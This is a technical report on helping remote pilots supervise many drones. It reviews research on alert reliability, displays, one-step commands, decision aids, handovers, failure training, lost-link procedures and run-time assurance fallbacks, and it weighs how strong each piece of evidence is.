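The number of aircraft a pilot can help depends on how soon the pilot notices and understands a problem, and on how long each aircraft then needs the pilot's attention. Designers can shorten both times. Researchers have tested some methods in simulators, while other methods are based on accident reports or the judgement of experienced people.

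### When to sound an alert

An alerting system can raise a false alarm when nothing has failed, or miss a real failure. Making the system more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms, a trade-off designers have generally accepted.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, measured how false alarms and missed failures affect pilots. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew one simulated aircraft through nine legs of a mission. They reported on targets, looked for small camouflaged objects along the way and watched gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alert, and another had an audible alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right 60% of the time. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other missed three failures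 and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected by busy pilots | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time of busy pilots | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Response time of pilots who were not busy | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, when busy | No alert | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
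| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges, when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Busy pilots with an unreliable alert detected fewer failures than pilots with no alert. False alarms were the most harmful. Pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges and several more to check the alert, even though at least two in three of their alerts were real. When pilots were not busy, they detected every failure and even a poor alert made them faster, so a company that tested the alert only under those conditions would conclude that it worked.

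The exact percentages are uncertain because the statistical tests appear to cover only about 30 pilots, with seven or eight per group. But the overall effect of reliability on busy pilots was highly significant.

In this experiment, pilots who knew that their alert missed some failures relied on it less, although designers often worry that such an alert will make pilots rely on it too much. These pilots watched the gauges more than pilots without any alert, and had less attention left for finding objects. The pilots with the perfect alert watched the gauges least and would probably have been the most vulnerable to a first miss, which the experiment did not test. Over-reliance is therefore a greater danger with an alert that has always worked, and a pilot whose drones almost never fail is in that position.

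*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants. False alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) challenged that conclusion with an experiment in which 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Over 80 trials, one group's alert gave 32 false alarms and another's missed 32 failures. The group with false alarms was worse at telling failures from normal readings. Its tracking also suffered while the alert was silent, which suggests that these students had stopped trusting the alert's silence as well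 as its alarms. The students whose alert missed failures caught about 95% of those failures, but they had been warned, and half of all trials contained a failure.

Real failures are much rarer, so a larger share of alerts will be false. Suppose a drone has a serious failure on one flight in 10,000, and the software detects every one but also raises a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. In 100,000 flights, the pilots receive 10 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 9% of alerts are real. For two in three alerts to be real, the company would have to cut false alarms to one in 20,000 flights. The busy pilots in the 2005 experiment responded badly even when about two in three alerts were real.

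Changing the alert threshold alone will rarely be enough. The software can also take a harmless step on weak evidence, such as holding position in open airspace, and reserve the urgent sound for cases where the pilot has to act. Detect-and-avoid systems already separate cautions from warnings. Urgent alerts need sound because pilots in Williams's study responded almost twice as fast when they heard the alert as when they only saw it.

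The control station should rank alerts by how soon the pilot must act. A drone that must turn back within 20 seconds should appear above one with a slowly weakening battery, whichever alert came first. When one fault sets off several alarms, the station should group them under the likely cause so the pilot doesn't have to work out which came first. The NTSB's criticism of the unordered warnings at Nogales supports this, but that evidence comes from an accident, not from a measured improvement.

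### What the display should show

After an alert, the pilot needs to know what the automation is doing, what it will do next and how much time is left to change it. Most displays show the raw readings, and the pilot has to work out the deadline. For the drone with 400 seconds of battery left, 2 km from home, a useful display would show that the pilot has 140 seconds to order a return and 340 seconds to order a landing nearby, and would update both times when the wind changed.

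Showing the mode is useful only if the pilot can tell from it what the aircraft will do. At Boscombe Down, the crew needed to know that the software had recorded a landing at 325 feet and would lower the nose near the runway. A message such as "landing registered, nose will lower" would have contradicted the height reading beside it, giving the crew a reason to abort.

The display should also show the age of the data. A frozen height reading looks the same as a steady one unless a counter shows how many seconds have passed since the last message from the aircraft.

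A pilot supervising 30 aircraft cannot read all of this for each of them. The station can show full details for an aircraft that has departed from its plan and a brief status for the rest, but that status must include enough to reveal a problem. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer describe a display that summarised the priority, assignment and progress of tasks for a team controlling uncrewed vehicles. When they evaluated it, they found that critical information needed to be easier to reach and that important details about each vehicle's task should appear at the top level.

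That evaluation tested what users could find but did not test whether they rescued more aircraft. To test a mode display, a researcher would have to give pilots the same confusing failure with and without the display, then count correct and unnecessary interventions.

### Commands that take one step

NASA researchers have tested a control station built around "plays", orders that each set off a sequence of actions. The term comes from team sports. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues gave pilots three plays. One sent aircraft back to base, another landed them at a preselected site, and the third gave one aircraft's unfinished route to another. The pilot could apply a play to one, several or all aircraft, and could preview it before carrying it out.

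The preview lets a pilot catch a mistake, but it takes time. Among pilots with an automated assistant, those with recorded times took about 7.5 seconds on average from opening the preview to giving the order. Half of the pilots with the assistant gave their first order without a preview. Skipping the preview may be sensible for a return to base but not for a landing beside a road.

Selecting the wrong aircraft is a particular hazard when one station controls many. The pilot of the Melbourne light show sent the first hold command with no drones selected. In NASA's simulation with up to five aircraft, pilots had to select an aircraft before they could steer it clear of traffic. A designer can put the command buttons inside the alert, so that a command goes to the aircraft that raised it. Each button can also name its target, as in "Land drone 17" or "Land all 20 drones". A new alert should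 not change which aircraft are selected.

Asking the pilot to confirm every command is a poor safeguard. In the earlier example, where the equipment left the pilot 13 of the 20 seconds, a two-second confirmation would reduce the share of responses made in time from 70% to 58%. Pilots may also learn to click through a question they see many times a day. Confirmation makes most sense for irreversible commands, such as stopping the motors. A hold command can usually take effect at once, because the pilot can cancel it.

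Hand-flying controls belong mainly on stations for aircraft within the pilot's sight. A station with a stick must show whether the stick is active and what the automation will do when the pilot lets go.

### Two tests of decision aids

When an area of airspace closes without warning, several drones may need new routes at once. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (2022), Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues simulated such closures during package deliveries, varying how many aircraft each closure affected and how much the automation helped with rerouting.

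With automated support, pilots rerouted the aircraft faster and more efficiently and reported a significantly lower workload. They were not significantly better at avoiding the closed area, because nearly all of them avoided it without support. Terrain in the way made the task harder, and pilots often had to send an aircraft more than one revised route.

Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the pilots in the study stayed at home and told a researcher in the laboratory what to enter. Every response time therefore includes the spoken instruction and the researcher's typing. The researcher may also have prevented slips, such as selecting the wrong aircraft, that the pilots would have made themselves. The difference between the conditions is more informative than the times, and shows that the aid reduced the pilots' effort. With tighter deadlines, the aid might also have saved aircraft.

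Dulchinos and colleagues tested a different aid, an automated assistant, with ten certified drone pilots. Each pilot supervised four small aircraft mapping a wildfire and the lines that bulldozers were clearing around it. Each flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without. In one type of trial, a single aircraft's battery drained abnormally fast, and in the other, a weather inversion reduced visibility for all four.

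The assistant displayed the risk to the mission as a number from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message whenever the number changed. When it reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected the affected aircraft. Pilots could type "why" to see the reasons. Without the assistant, they had to notice the problem themselves from the battery and weather information.

| | With the assistant | Without the assistant |
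|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the failing battery | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the poor visibility | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time to first order, battery | 43 s (5 pilots) | 78 s (2 pilots) |
| Average time to first order, visibility | 34 s (10 pilots) | 67 s (5 pilots) |

The number of pilots who acted matters more than how quickly they acted, because the average times leave out every pilot who never did. For the battery, eight pilots acted with the assistant but not without it, and none did the reverse. If the assistant had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. For visibility, the same calculation gives about 6%. Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in objective performance in their summary, which understates the battery result.

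The general ratings of awareness, workload and trust that pilots gave after each trial did not show the assistant's benefit. Pilots rated their situational awareness at 27.3 out of 46 with the assistant and 27.4 without it, although most had overlooked a failing battery in the unassisted trials. Workload and trust ratings were also similar. Later questionnaires, which asked directly about the control station and the assistant, favoured the assistant. Nine of the ten pilots strongly agreed that it was useful. When asked whether the station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events, they gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.0 without it, a statistically significant difference. All ten found the displayed information sufficient with the assistant, compared with seven without it.

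The experiment doesn't show which part of the assistant helped. The assistant detected the problem, announced it and recommended a response, while the unassisted pilots had no such help. A plain battery alarm might have worked as well. The researchers had also scripted the recommendations to suit the two events, so no pilot had to reject bad advice. Nine pilots followed the recommendations both times, and the tenth acted before the assistant made one. Given what false alarms did to the busy student pilots, the obvious next step is to test the assistant with some wrong recommendations.

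Several pilots wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked. One complained that the explanation of the risk score disappeared too quickly to read. A short reason beside the recommendation would help the pilot judge it in the few seconds available.

### Handing an aircraft to another pilot or station

A pilot may hand over an aircraft at the end of a shift, when a control station fails or when too many aircraft need help at once. The following procedure is based on expert advice and lessons from accidents, but no experiment has tested it as a whole.

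1. **Brief.** The outgoing pilot gives the aircraft's position, height, speed, clearances, faults and lost-link plan. The incoming pilot repeats the critical points.
2. **Match control settings.** The incoming pilot compares every lever, switch and selected mode with the aircraft's current state, including controls that have another function on the old station.
3. **Confirm authority.** The outgoing pilot offers control and the incoming pilot accepts it aloud. Both check that their stations name the same pilot.
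4. **Confirm response.** The incoming pilot sends a small, harmless command, such as a slight change of heading, and checks that the aircraft obeys and its engine readings stay normal.
5. **Release.** The outgoing pilot keeps the old station ready to take the aircraft back until the incoming pilot reports that it is responding.

The Nogales crash followed a skipped checklist, so a written procedure is weak protection when a pilot is hurried. A better station would compare the settings itself and block the transfer if they differed. It should use the aircraft's last reported state, because a frozen station may be unable to report its own settings. In an emergency, the pilots can shorten the briefing, but they still have to match the controls that could stop the engine.

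NASA has asked experts how handovers should work when several pilots share large cargo aircraft. *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* (Wolter and Davikoff) describes eight days of discussions in May 2022 with six pilots, six air traffic controllers and a dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground. Three of the pilots had flown uncrewed aircraft. Only two of the 25 scenarios discussed were written about handovers, but the subject came up in nearly all of them.

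The pilots generally preferred to keep an aircraft in trouble and hand over a healthy one, because a healthy aircraft takes less explaining. But when the healthy aircraft was approaching a busy airport and the troubled one was cruising in quiet airspace, they preferred to hand over the troubled one, because the busy approach would be harder to explain and the incoming pilot would have more time to learn about the fault.

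The experts wanted the incoming pilot to already know the area and have spare capacity. They suggested seating pilots in groups by region, so that one could watch a flight over a colleague's shoulder before taking it. Software could estimate each pilot's workload and suggest who should receive an aircraft, and that pilot should be able to review the flight and refuse it. They preferred planned handovers to happen during a quiet part of the flight, just before the aircraft contacts its next controller.

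They also proposed that software fill in the handover checklist and that the incoming pilot check every item. The outgoing pilot could keep notes during the flight to preserve details that no sensor records, such as a controller's warning of a later route change.

The experts gave little support to keeping pilots on standby for emergencies, because they wanted to use staff efficiently. That concern about cost does not show that a company can do without spare pilots. Suppose that during a storm a pilot needs two minutes to divert a drone, or one minute to brief a colleague who will divert it instead. Handing over saves the pilot one minute but takes three minutes of the colleague's time, one for the briefing and two for the diversion. If the storm is already keeping the colleague busy, the drone just waits for the colleague instead of the pilot. The experts' suggestion that dispatchers predict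 busy periods is more promising, because pilots could then hand over aircraft before the storm arrives.

The group could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other. A company has to settle this in its own procedures, because an aircraft may fail between the third and fifth steps of the handover.

Wolter and Davikoff cite earlier tests, including those by Chandarana, Sadler and colleagues in *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications*, as evidence that better handover methods can improve performance. Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (*Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams*, 2024) developed three interfaces for passing vehicles between teams and assessed their usability. A safety assessment also needs to measure how often the incoming pilot overlooks a fault or leaves a control in the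 wrong position.

### Practising failures that rarely happen

NASA's Langley Research Center had to train its own remote pilots before it could fly small drones beyond visual line of sight. Until then, its control station operators had worked under a safety pilot in the field who could take over. Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues describe in *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program* how five experienced operators learned to work without a safety pilot.

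The trainees spent most of the course in a simulator that used the same type of autopilot as the real drone. They learned the systems, flew normal missions and then faced nine emergencies in random order. These included a failed motor, a rapidly draining battery, traffic near the geofence and the loss of both links while another aircraft approached. When a single link failed, trainees had to move to a backup station and, after 15 seconds, order the drone home.

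In one scenario, the drone lost satellite navigation and began to land automatically while the wind pushed it towards the boundary. The trainee had to track the drone with radar and a separate traffic display, then decide whether to let it land or stop its motors. The exercise is valuable because pilots may hesitate to destroy an aircraft, and they cannot safely rehearse that decision with a real one.

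The instructors made trainees explain each step and the reason for it. Some confident trainees, who had flown often and recently, skipped steps and turned out to have a superficial or wrong understanding of certain systems. Testing the confident group on speed alone would have been misleading. Less confident trainees responded late and spoke little to the crew, but improved as they learned why the procedures worked.

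The instructors said four-hour sessions worked best because trainees absorbed less after that. When two or three weeks passed between sessions, trainees forgot some of the material and had to review it. The programme requires pilots to stay current within 90 days, but the trainees' forgetting suggests that emergency procedures may need more frequent practice, although experienced pilots may retain more than trainees.

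All five trainees passed, and each then flew three or four live flights as the responsible pilot. This is weak evidence that the course improves intervention, because the instructors judged success themselves and the programme didn't compare the trainees with an untrained or differently trained group. Revesz and colleagues recommend a control group, tests before and after training, and objective measures such as eye tracking.

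The trainees couldn't predict which failure would come because the order was random, but they knew that something would fail. An unannounced drill during an ordinary shift would be closer to a real emergency. The software could add a simulated aircraft to the pilot's display and make it fail, much as airport security staff are shown fictional weapons in X-ray images. It would have to cancel the drill as soon as a real aircraft needed help.

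Drills would also produce measurements that short experiments cannot. If 25 pilots each did one drill a month, the company would collect 300 results a year. This is about enough to test for a miss rate below 1%, although repeated drills with the same pilots are not fully independent. Some drills should contain harmless irregularities, so that pilots do not learn to intervene whenever something looks odd.

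Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite a flight simulation in which people detected automation errors better after ten minutes of monitoring by hand. A company could try this by having pilots check the health of selected aircraft without automated help for a short part of each shift, while the normal alerts stay active in the background.

These studies do not establish a safe shift length. Langley's four-hour figure applies to learning, and Wohleber and colleagues measured the decline within two hours in surveillance tasks. Changing pilots every two hours is a reasonable starting point, but it requires three handovers over an eight-hour day, and each could cause errors. Before choosing an interval, a company should compare missed drills late in a shift with mistakes after handovers.

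### How strong the evidence is

| Measure | Support so far | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding sound to a visual alert | Experiment: faster responses and fewer misses in traffic conflicts | Failures on board, after hours without an alert |
| Reducing false alarms | Experiments: better detection and faster responses when busy | Realistically rare failures |
| Assistant that detects problems and recommends a response | Small experiment: more pilots acted | Comparison with a plain alarm; wrong recommendations |
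| Automated help with rerouting | Experiment: faster, with less workload, but no significant gain in success | Tighter deadlines |
| Showing mode, intention and time left | Accident lessons and expert judgement | Correct and unnecessary interventions with and without the display |
| Commands tied to a named aircraft | Accident lessons and expert judgement | Rate of commands sent to the wrong aircraft |
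| Five-step handover | Accident lessons and expert judgement | Faults overlooked and settings left wrong after a handover |
| Simulator practice of failures | Instructors' judgement of five trainees | Comparison group; retention after several months |
| Unannounced drills and shorter shifts | Mostly expert judgement | Missed failures on ordinary shifts |

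## Deciding what the aircraft does when the pilot cannot act

Better alerts and training help only a pilot who has a working link and enough time. When a motor fails in flight or the link breaks, the aircraft has to carry out a response that its designers chose beforehand, without knowing where the aircraft would be.

### Matching the response to the failure

Designers have seven basic responses to choose from.

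| Response | What it needs | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A sound route ahead; energy to finish it | Towards a storm, closed airspace or high ground |
| Hold | A position fix; energy; room to hover or circle | In another aircraft's path; in wind stronger than the aircraft can fly against |
| Return | A position fix; a clear way back; energy for the flight and the landing | Into a strong headwind; back through the hazard that caused the failure |
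| Divert | As for a return, plus a site that is still free | At a site that someone has occupied since the planners checked it |
| Land at once | Thrust, control and a height reading; clear ground below | Over a road, a crowd or water |
| Parachute | Enough height to open; a trigger that does not depend on the failed part | In strong wind; near power lines |
| Stop the motors | A reliable trigger; empty ground wherever the aircraft could fall | Over people |

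A designer can start by ruling out every response that depends on what has failed. Suppose a delivery drone loses satellite navigation and its link to the pilot at once. It cannot safely hold, return or divert, because all three require it to know its position. If it continues on compass and speed alone, it will drift further off its route every minute. It can still land, if it can measure its height and find clear ground, or deploy its parachute.

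A parachute is not always safer than stopping the motors. If the parachute takes two seconds to open, a hovering drone that loses all lift first falls about 20 metres. Under an open parachute, a drone descending at 5 metres per second takes 24 seconds to fall 120 metres, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries it 240 metres sideways in that time. Without a parachute, it would hit the ground from that height after about five seconds, much closer to where it failed but fast enough to kill. The parachute is clearly better over a town, but stopping the motors may be less dangerous over an empty field beside a crowd.

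The next table gives reasonable starting points for a small delivery drone. Each response can fail too, so each needs a successor.

| Failure | First automatic response | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Motor or motor arm fails | Parachute | Nothing at low height, so planners must keep the route away from people |
| Traffic conflict with no link or too little time for the pilot | Short avoidance manoeuvre, then back to the route | Land, if the ground is clear |
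| Aircraft about to cross its boundary | Stop and hold, or turn back | Termination while the aircraft would still fall inside the clear area |
| Position and link both lost | Land using height and ground sensors | Parachute |
| Battery too weak to get home, link lost | Divert to the nearest prepared site | Land at once |
| Main flight computer fails | Backup computer flies to a prepared site | Parachute |
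| Link lost, aircraft healthy | Continue, then follow the lost-link plan | Land at a prepared site |

### One rule from four directions

A lost-link response that is sensible in one location can be dangerous in another. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues simulated uncrewed cargo aircraft flying to Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas. After losing the link, each aircraft followed guidance from RTCA, a US standards body. Under that guidance, an aircraft that is not yet on a published arrival route flies straight to the start of its landing approach, which for this runway is north-west of the Dallas-Fort Worth area.

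The NASA researchers simulated 99 flights, eleven on each of nine routes, through recorded traffic from a morning in January 2022. They counted the other aircraft that came within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of the simulated aircraft.

| Flight from | Median on the planned route | Median on the standard lost-link route |
|---|---|---|
| Lubbock, north-west | 4 | 4 |
| Austin, south-west | 6 | 4 |
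| Little Rock, north-east | 6 | 4 |
| Shreveport, south-east | 7 | 8 |

Under the rule, aircraft from Austin and Little Rock fly around the busy area, but those from Shreveport fly directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the busiest airports in the world. When the researchers sent the Shreveport flights around the south side instead, the median fell from 8 to 4.

The recorded traffic could not react, so these numbers are counts of aircraft that a controller or another pilot would have had to move, not of near-collisions. They also varied widely between flights on the same route. But an operator could have found the problem with the Shreveport route by drawing it on a map.

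### Lost link, step by step

A link usually weakens before it fails, so the aircraft needs a rule for deciding when the link is lost. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a sequence for large aircraft that fly under air traffic control. The version below adds the reconnection attempts and the final landing.

1. The link degrades and a timer starts. A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) proposes 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere.
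2. When the timer runs out, the aircraft declares lost link and changes its transponder code to 7400, which controllers see on their screens.
3. It continues on its current route for a set period, so that controllers can move other traffic.
4. It begins its stored plan, which may be to finish the planned route, hold at a chosen point or divert.
5. It keeps trying to reconnect. If the link returns, the pilot and the controller agree on a way back to normal flight.
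6. If the link does not return, the aircraft flies its stored approach and lands, or ends the flight at a place that planners chose beforehand.

A short timer makes the aircraft abandon its route over brief interruptions, but a long one delays the stored plan. At 160 knots, an aircraft covers nearly 11 nautical miles in 240 seconds. Waiting also uses energy. The drone in the earlier battery example had to start for home within 140 seconds, so if its plan had first held for three minutes to reconnect, it could not have made it back.

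The stored plan also has to change as the flight proceeds, or it may lead the aircraft into high ground, as one crew's outdated plan would have done. A control station could test the plan from the aircraft's current position every few seconds and warn the pilot of any danger while the link still works.

### What controllers need to know

The FAA introduced code 7400 to its controllers in a notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016). According to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*, the UK planned to start using it on 7 May 2026, although ICAO had not yet recognised it. A controller who sees the older code for radio failure can assume that a pilot on board can still see and steer, whereas 7400 means that nobody is steering.

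Controllers cannot tell from the code where the aircraft will go. The lost-link paragraph in the FAA's order for controllers, reproduced as *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, therefore requires a procedure that gives at least the route, holding points, altitudes, communications and pre-planned termination points. Controllers must have the procedure at their positions in its simplest form.

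In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (2020), Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues measured how long controllers need to deal with this information. Ten working controllers each handled simulated high-altitude traffic in the FAA's laboratory. In most scenarios, one uncrewed aircraft lost its link, and the controller received its new route one or four minutes after code 7400 appeared. The aircraft turned onto that route two or four minutes later.

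The controller received the route from the remote pilot over a working radio, from a manager on a printed sheet, or on screen, ready to accept. The controller then had to enter it into the traffic system so that controllers in neighbouring sectors could see it.

| Delivery | Average time to first entry | Average time to final entry | Workload from the lost link (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot by radio | 105 s | 228 s | 5.8 |
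| Printed sheet | 43 s | 110 s | 5.4 |
| Sent to the screen | 58 s | 63 s | 3.5 |

If the aircraft turned after two minutes, a controller who took the average 228 seconds would finish entering the new route 108 seconds after the aircraft had left its old one. Reading out seven route elements also blocked the radio frequency, and the controller could mishear them. Automatic delivery was much faster, but one controller never entered the route because he overlooked the small "T" that showed it had arrived.

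Thompson and colleagues recommend that controllers receive the lost-link information within two minutes, and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after that, particularly when the information is not delivered automatically. The experiment tested delivery delays of one and four minutes, so the two-minute limit is a judgement between them. In their detailed conclusions, they accept a delivery delay of up to four minutes but prefer a shorter one. They also suggest that delaying the turn by about seven minutes, by which time nearly all controllers had finished, might prepare controllers best.

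The recommended two minutes plus four make six minutes of straight flight, which is 33 nautical miles for the study's 330-knot jet. If the aircraft also waits 240 seconds before it declares lost link, the total is ten minutes and 55 nautical miles. The stored plan therefore needs a route ahead that is safe for that whole distance.

Controllers in the study never had more than one lost-link aircraft at a time, but a satellite failure could affect many at once, and their stored plans might cross. There were only three losses of separation, none involving the lost-link aircraft, which is too few to compare the safety of the delays. Near airports, operators may be able to use procedures that controllers already know. In a companion FAA simulation, controllers rated lost-link procedures based on modified instrument procedures as effective.

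### A simple controller behind a complex one

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted at him over the radio to recover, but could do nothing else. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

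*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Kerianne Hobbs and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance. A main controller, which may be a person or complicated software, flies the aircraft. A monitor checks the aircraft's behaviour against a few limits, and switches to a simple backup controller if the aircraft is about to reach a point where it could no longer stay within those limits.

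The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no driver can save it. In the same way, a drone flying at 15 metres per second towards its geofence needs room to stop. If it can brake at 3 metres per second squared, it needs

15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres

The aircraft travels another 7.5 metres in the half second it takes to detect the problem and start braking, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 45 metres from the fence.

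The backup must also bring the aircraft to a state it can maintain. A quadcopter can hover or land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle in an area known to be clear. Neither can stay in the air forever, so the designer also has to check the energy supply.

With this arrangement, the designer does not have to prove that the complex controller never makes a mistake. The proof has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the backup. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup does not need to do the main controller's job, only to keep the aircraft safe or make it safe again. *Certified Control* (2021) cites the Boeing 777, which has a secondary controller based on the simpler control laws of the 747. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance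 proof of the backup with checks during flight. In its case study of F-16 groups, this method prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

The designer still has to decide how cautious the monitor should be. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a very conservative monitor switches to the backup too readily, while a lax one may let the aircraft leave its safe limits. The designer must also decide when to switch back. If control returns as soon as the aircraft is safe, the main controller may steer straight back towards the limit. A latched system keeps the backup in control until the aircraft meets a set condition.

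### What the monitor cannot catch

The most serious gap is that the monitor and the main controller can share a wrong reading. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) traces the signals in an aircraft flown by a neural network under such a monitor. The airframe sends the same estimate of the aircraft's state to the network, the monitor, the safety pilot and the test engineer. If a faulty sensor corrupts that estimate, the aircraft may lose separation, go out of control or cross its geofence. A remote pilot who receives the false estimate may have nothing to compare it with.

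The light-show drone in Durham had false estimates of its own position and height. A monitor that used those estimates would not have saved it, even with perfect software. A monitor needs at least one measurement from a different kind of sensor, because two identical lidars can misread the same cloud. When the sensors disagree and the monitor cannot tell which is wrong, the aircraft's response should not depend on either.

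The guarantee also holds only if the assumptions about the aircraft are correct. If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking from 3 to 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 64 metres to stop. A monitor that switches 45 metres from the fence would let it overshoot by about 19 metres. A monitor also doesn't protect against hazards that nobody wrote down as a limit. The crane at Tolleson stood inside the approved area, so a geofence would not have kept the drones away from it.

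### Avoiding boundaries and traffic

A geofence is one of the easier limits to monitor because the boundary stays in place and the aircraft needs to know only its own position and speed. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) proposes checking height, speed and location in flight and starting a contingency procedure if a check fails. Other aircraft are harder to monitor because they move, may be invisible to the sensors and may turn at the same moment as the uncrewed aircraft. A large aircraft that has lost its link still needs some way to avoid traffic without its pilot. Sakakeeny and colleagues expect such aircraft to carry detect and avoid equipment, perhaps with automatic manoeuvres.

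A drone might be able to avoid a helicopter only by crossing its own geofence, so the designer has to decide which takes priority. Avoiding a collision with a crewed aircraft should usually come first. If the geofence protects a crowd just outside it, the drone needs another way to avoid the aircraft, such as descending.

On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested the MK30 drone's "safe contingent land" function at Pendleton, Oregon, during the climb after a delivery, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. To create a combination of hazards, staff put a cart in the delivery area and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended, struck the cart and came to rest on the ground beside it. It then made an unintended climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Nobody was hurt, and Amazon reported no mechanical failure.

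The aircraft responded correctly to the threat above it but hit the obstacle below. The NTSB said the probable cause was the system's failure to stay clear of the obstacle, which led to a loss of control, but it did not explain why the aircraft climbed a second time. In the crashes of December 2024, MK30s had stopped their motors in the air after wrongly detecting a landing, whereas this one took off again after coming to rest. A fallback system therefore has to detect reliably when its task is complete. A single test can't establish a failure rate, but this one shows why designers should test aircraft against two hazards at once.

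### When the automation avoids the hazard itself

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues) compares automation that needs a person to avoid hazards with automation that avoids them itself. At Georgia Tech, 28 non-pilots sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and classified ships along a coast. The experiment simulated operators on board, so it included no link delay or loss, and its results apply only indirectly to remote pilots.

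In one mode, the automation followed a fixed search pattern, and the operator had to set new waypoints to keep the aircraft out of range of enemy ships. In the other, the automation steered the aircraft out of range itself, using a mathematical safety filter similar to run-time assurance. Damage was negligible in both modes when there were few ships, but automatic avoidance greatly reduced it when there were many, though missions took longer. Scores that combined damage and time also varied less between operators with automatic avoidance. The middle half of the scores spanned 0.057 points on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.163 when operators had to intervene.

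In a few of the busy runs, however, the filter could not find a path that satisfied all its limits, and it gave no warning. The aircraft flew on into a danger zone and took damage if the operator did not reroute it by hand. Operators who had watched the filter work had little reason to expect this failure. The filter should have alerted the operator as soon as it failed to find a path and started a prepared response, such as turning the aircraft back the way it came.

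Agbeyibor and colleagues also report that operators' awareness fell when the automation avoided ships itself. In the busy runs, 70.3% of operators passed the awareness question when they had to intervene, compared with 44.4% when the automation avoided the ships. The drop is weak evidence because the second question may have been harder. Operators were asked how many red targets had appeared when they had to intervene, but which quarter of the area had held the fewest ships when the automation avoided them. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the control station just as much in both modes.

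### Who has the last word

One argument for letting the pilot override the fallback when the two conflict is that the pilot may have information the sensors lack. For example, a drone's software might choose an empty car park for an emergency landing just as ground staff report children playing there. The fallback can also fail, and in the Georgia Tech study only the operator could then correct the course.

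The case for letting the fallback override the pilot is strongest when the pilot cannot act, like the unconscious F-16 student, or has misunderstood the situation. A remote pilot may also be seeing outdated information. Over a slow link, a command to turn left could reach the aircraft after its avoidance system has begun turning right, and cancelling that turn could cause the collision.

Watchkeeper's crash at Boscombe Down supports both positions. The automatic aborts protected the aircraft until the crew suppressed them, and the crew could still have saved it afterwards with their abort button. The crash would have been avoided if the crew and the automatic system could each have stopped the landing, with neither able to block the other. But the aircraft might then have circled until the weather cleared or its fuel ran low, so the crew would also have needed a plan for that.

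That suggests different rules for different actions. Either the pilot or the automation should be able to start a cautious, reversible action, such as stopping launches or abandoning an approach at a safe height. If only seconds remain and independent sensors detect the same danger, the automated fallback should finish its manoeuvre before accepting a contrary command. The pilot should have the final say on where to land when there are minutes left, within limits such as the remaining energy. Stopping the motors or releasing a parachute should require stronger evidence, whether the pilot or the automation initiates it, because ending a flight by mistake is itself an accident.

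A pilot sometimes needs to switch off a protection, for instance when a broken sensor keeps triggering it. The override should disable only that protection, show the pilot what the aircraft will do without it, and expire after one approach or a few minutes.

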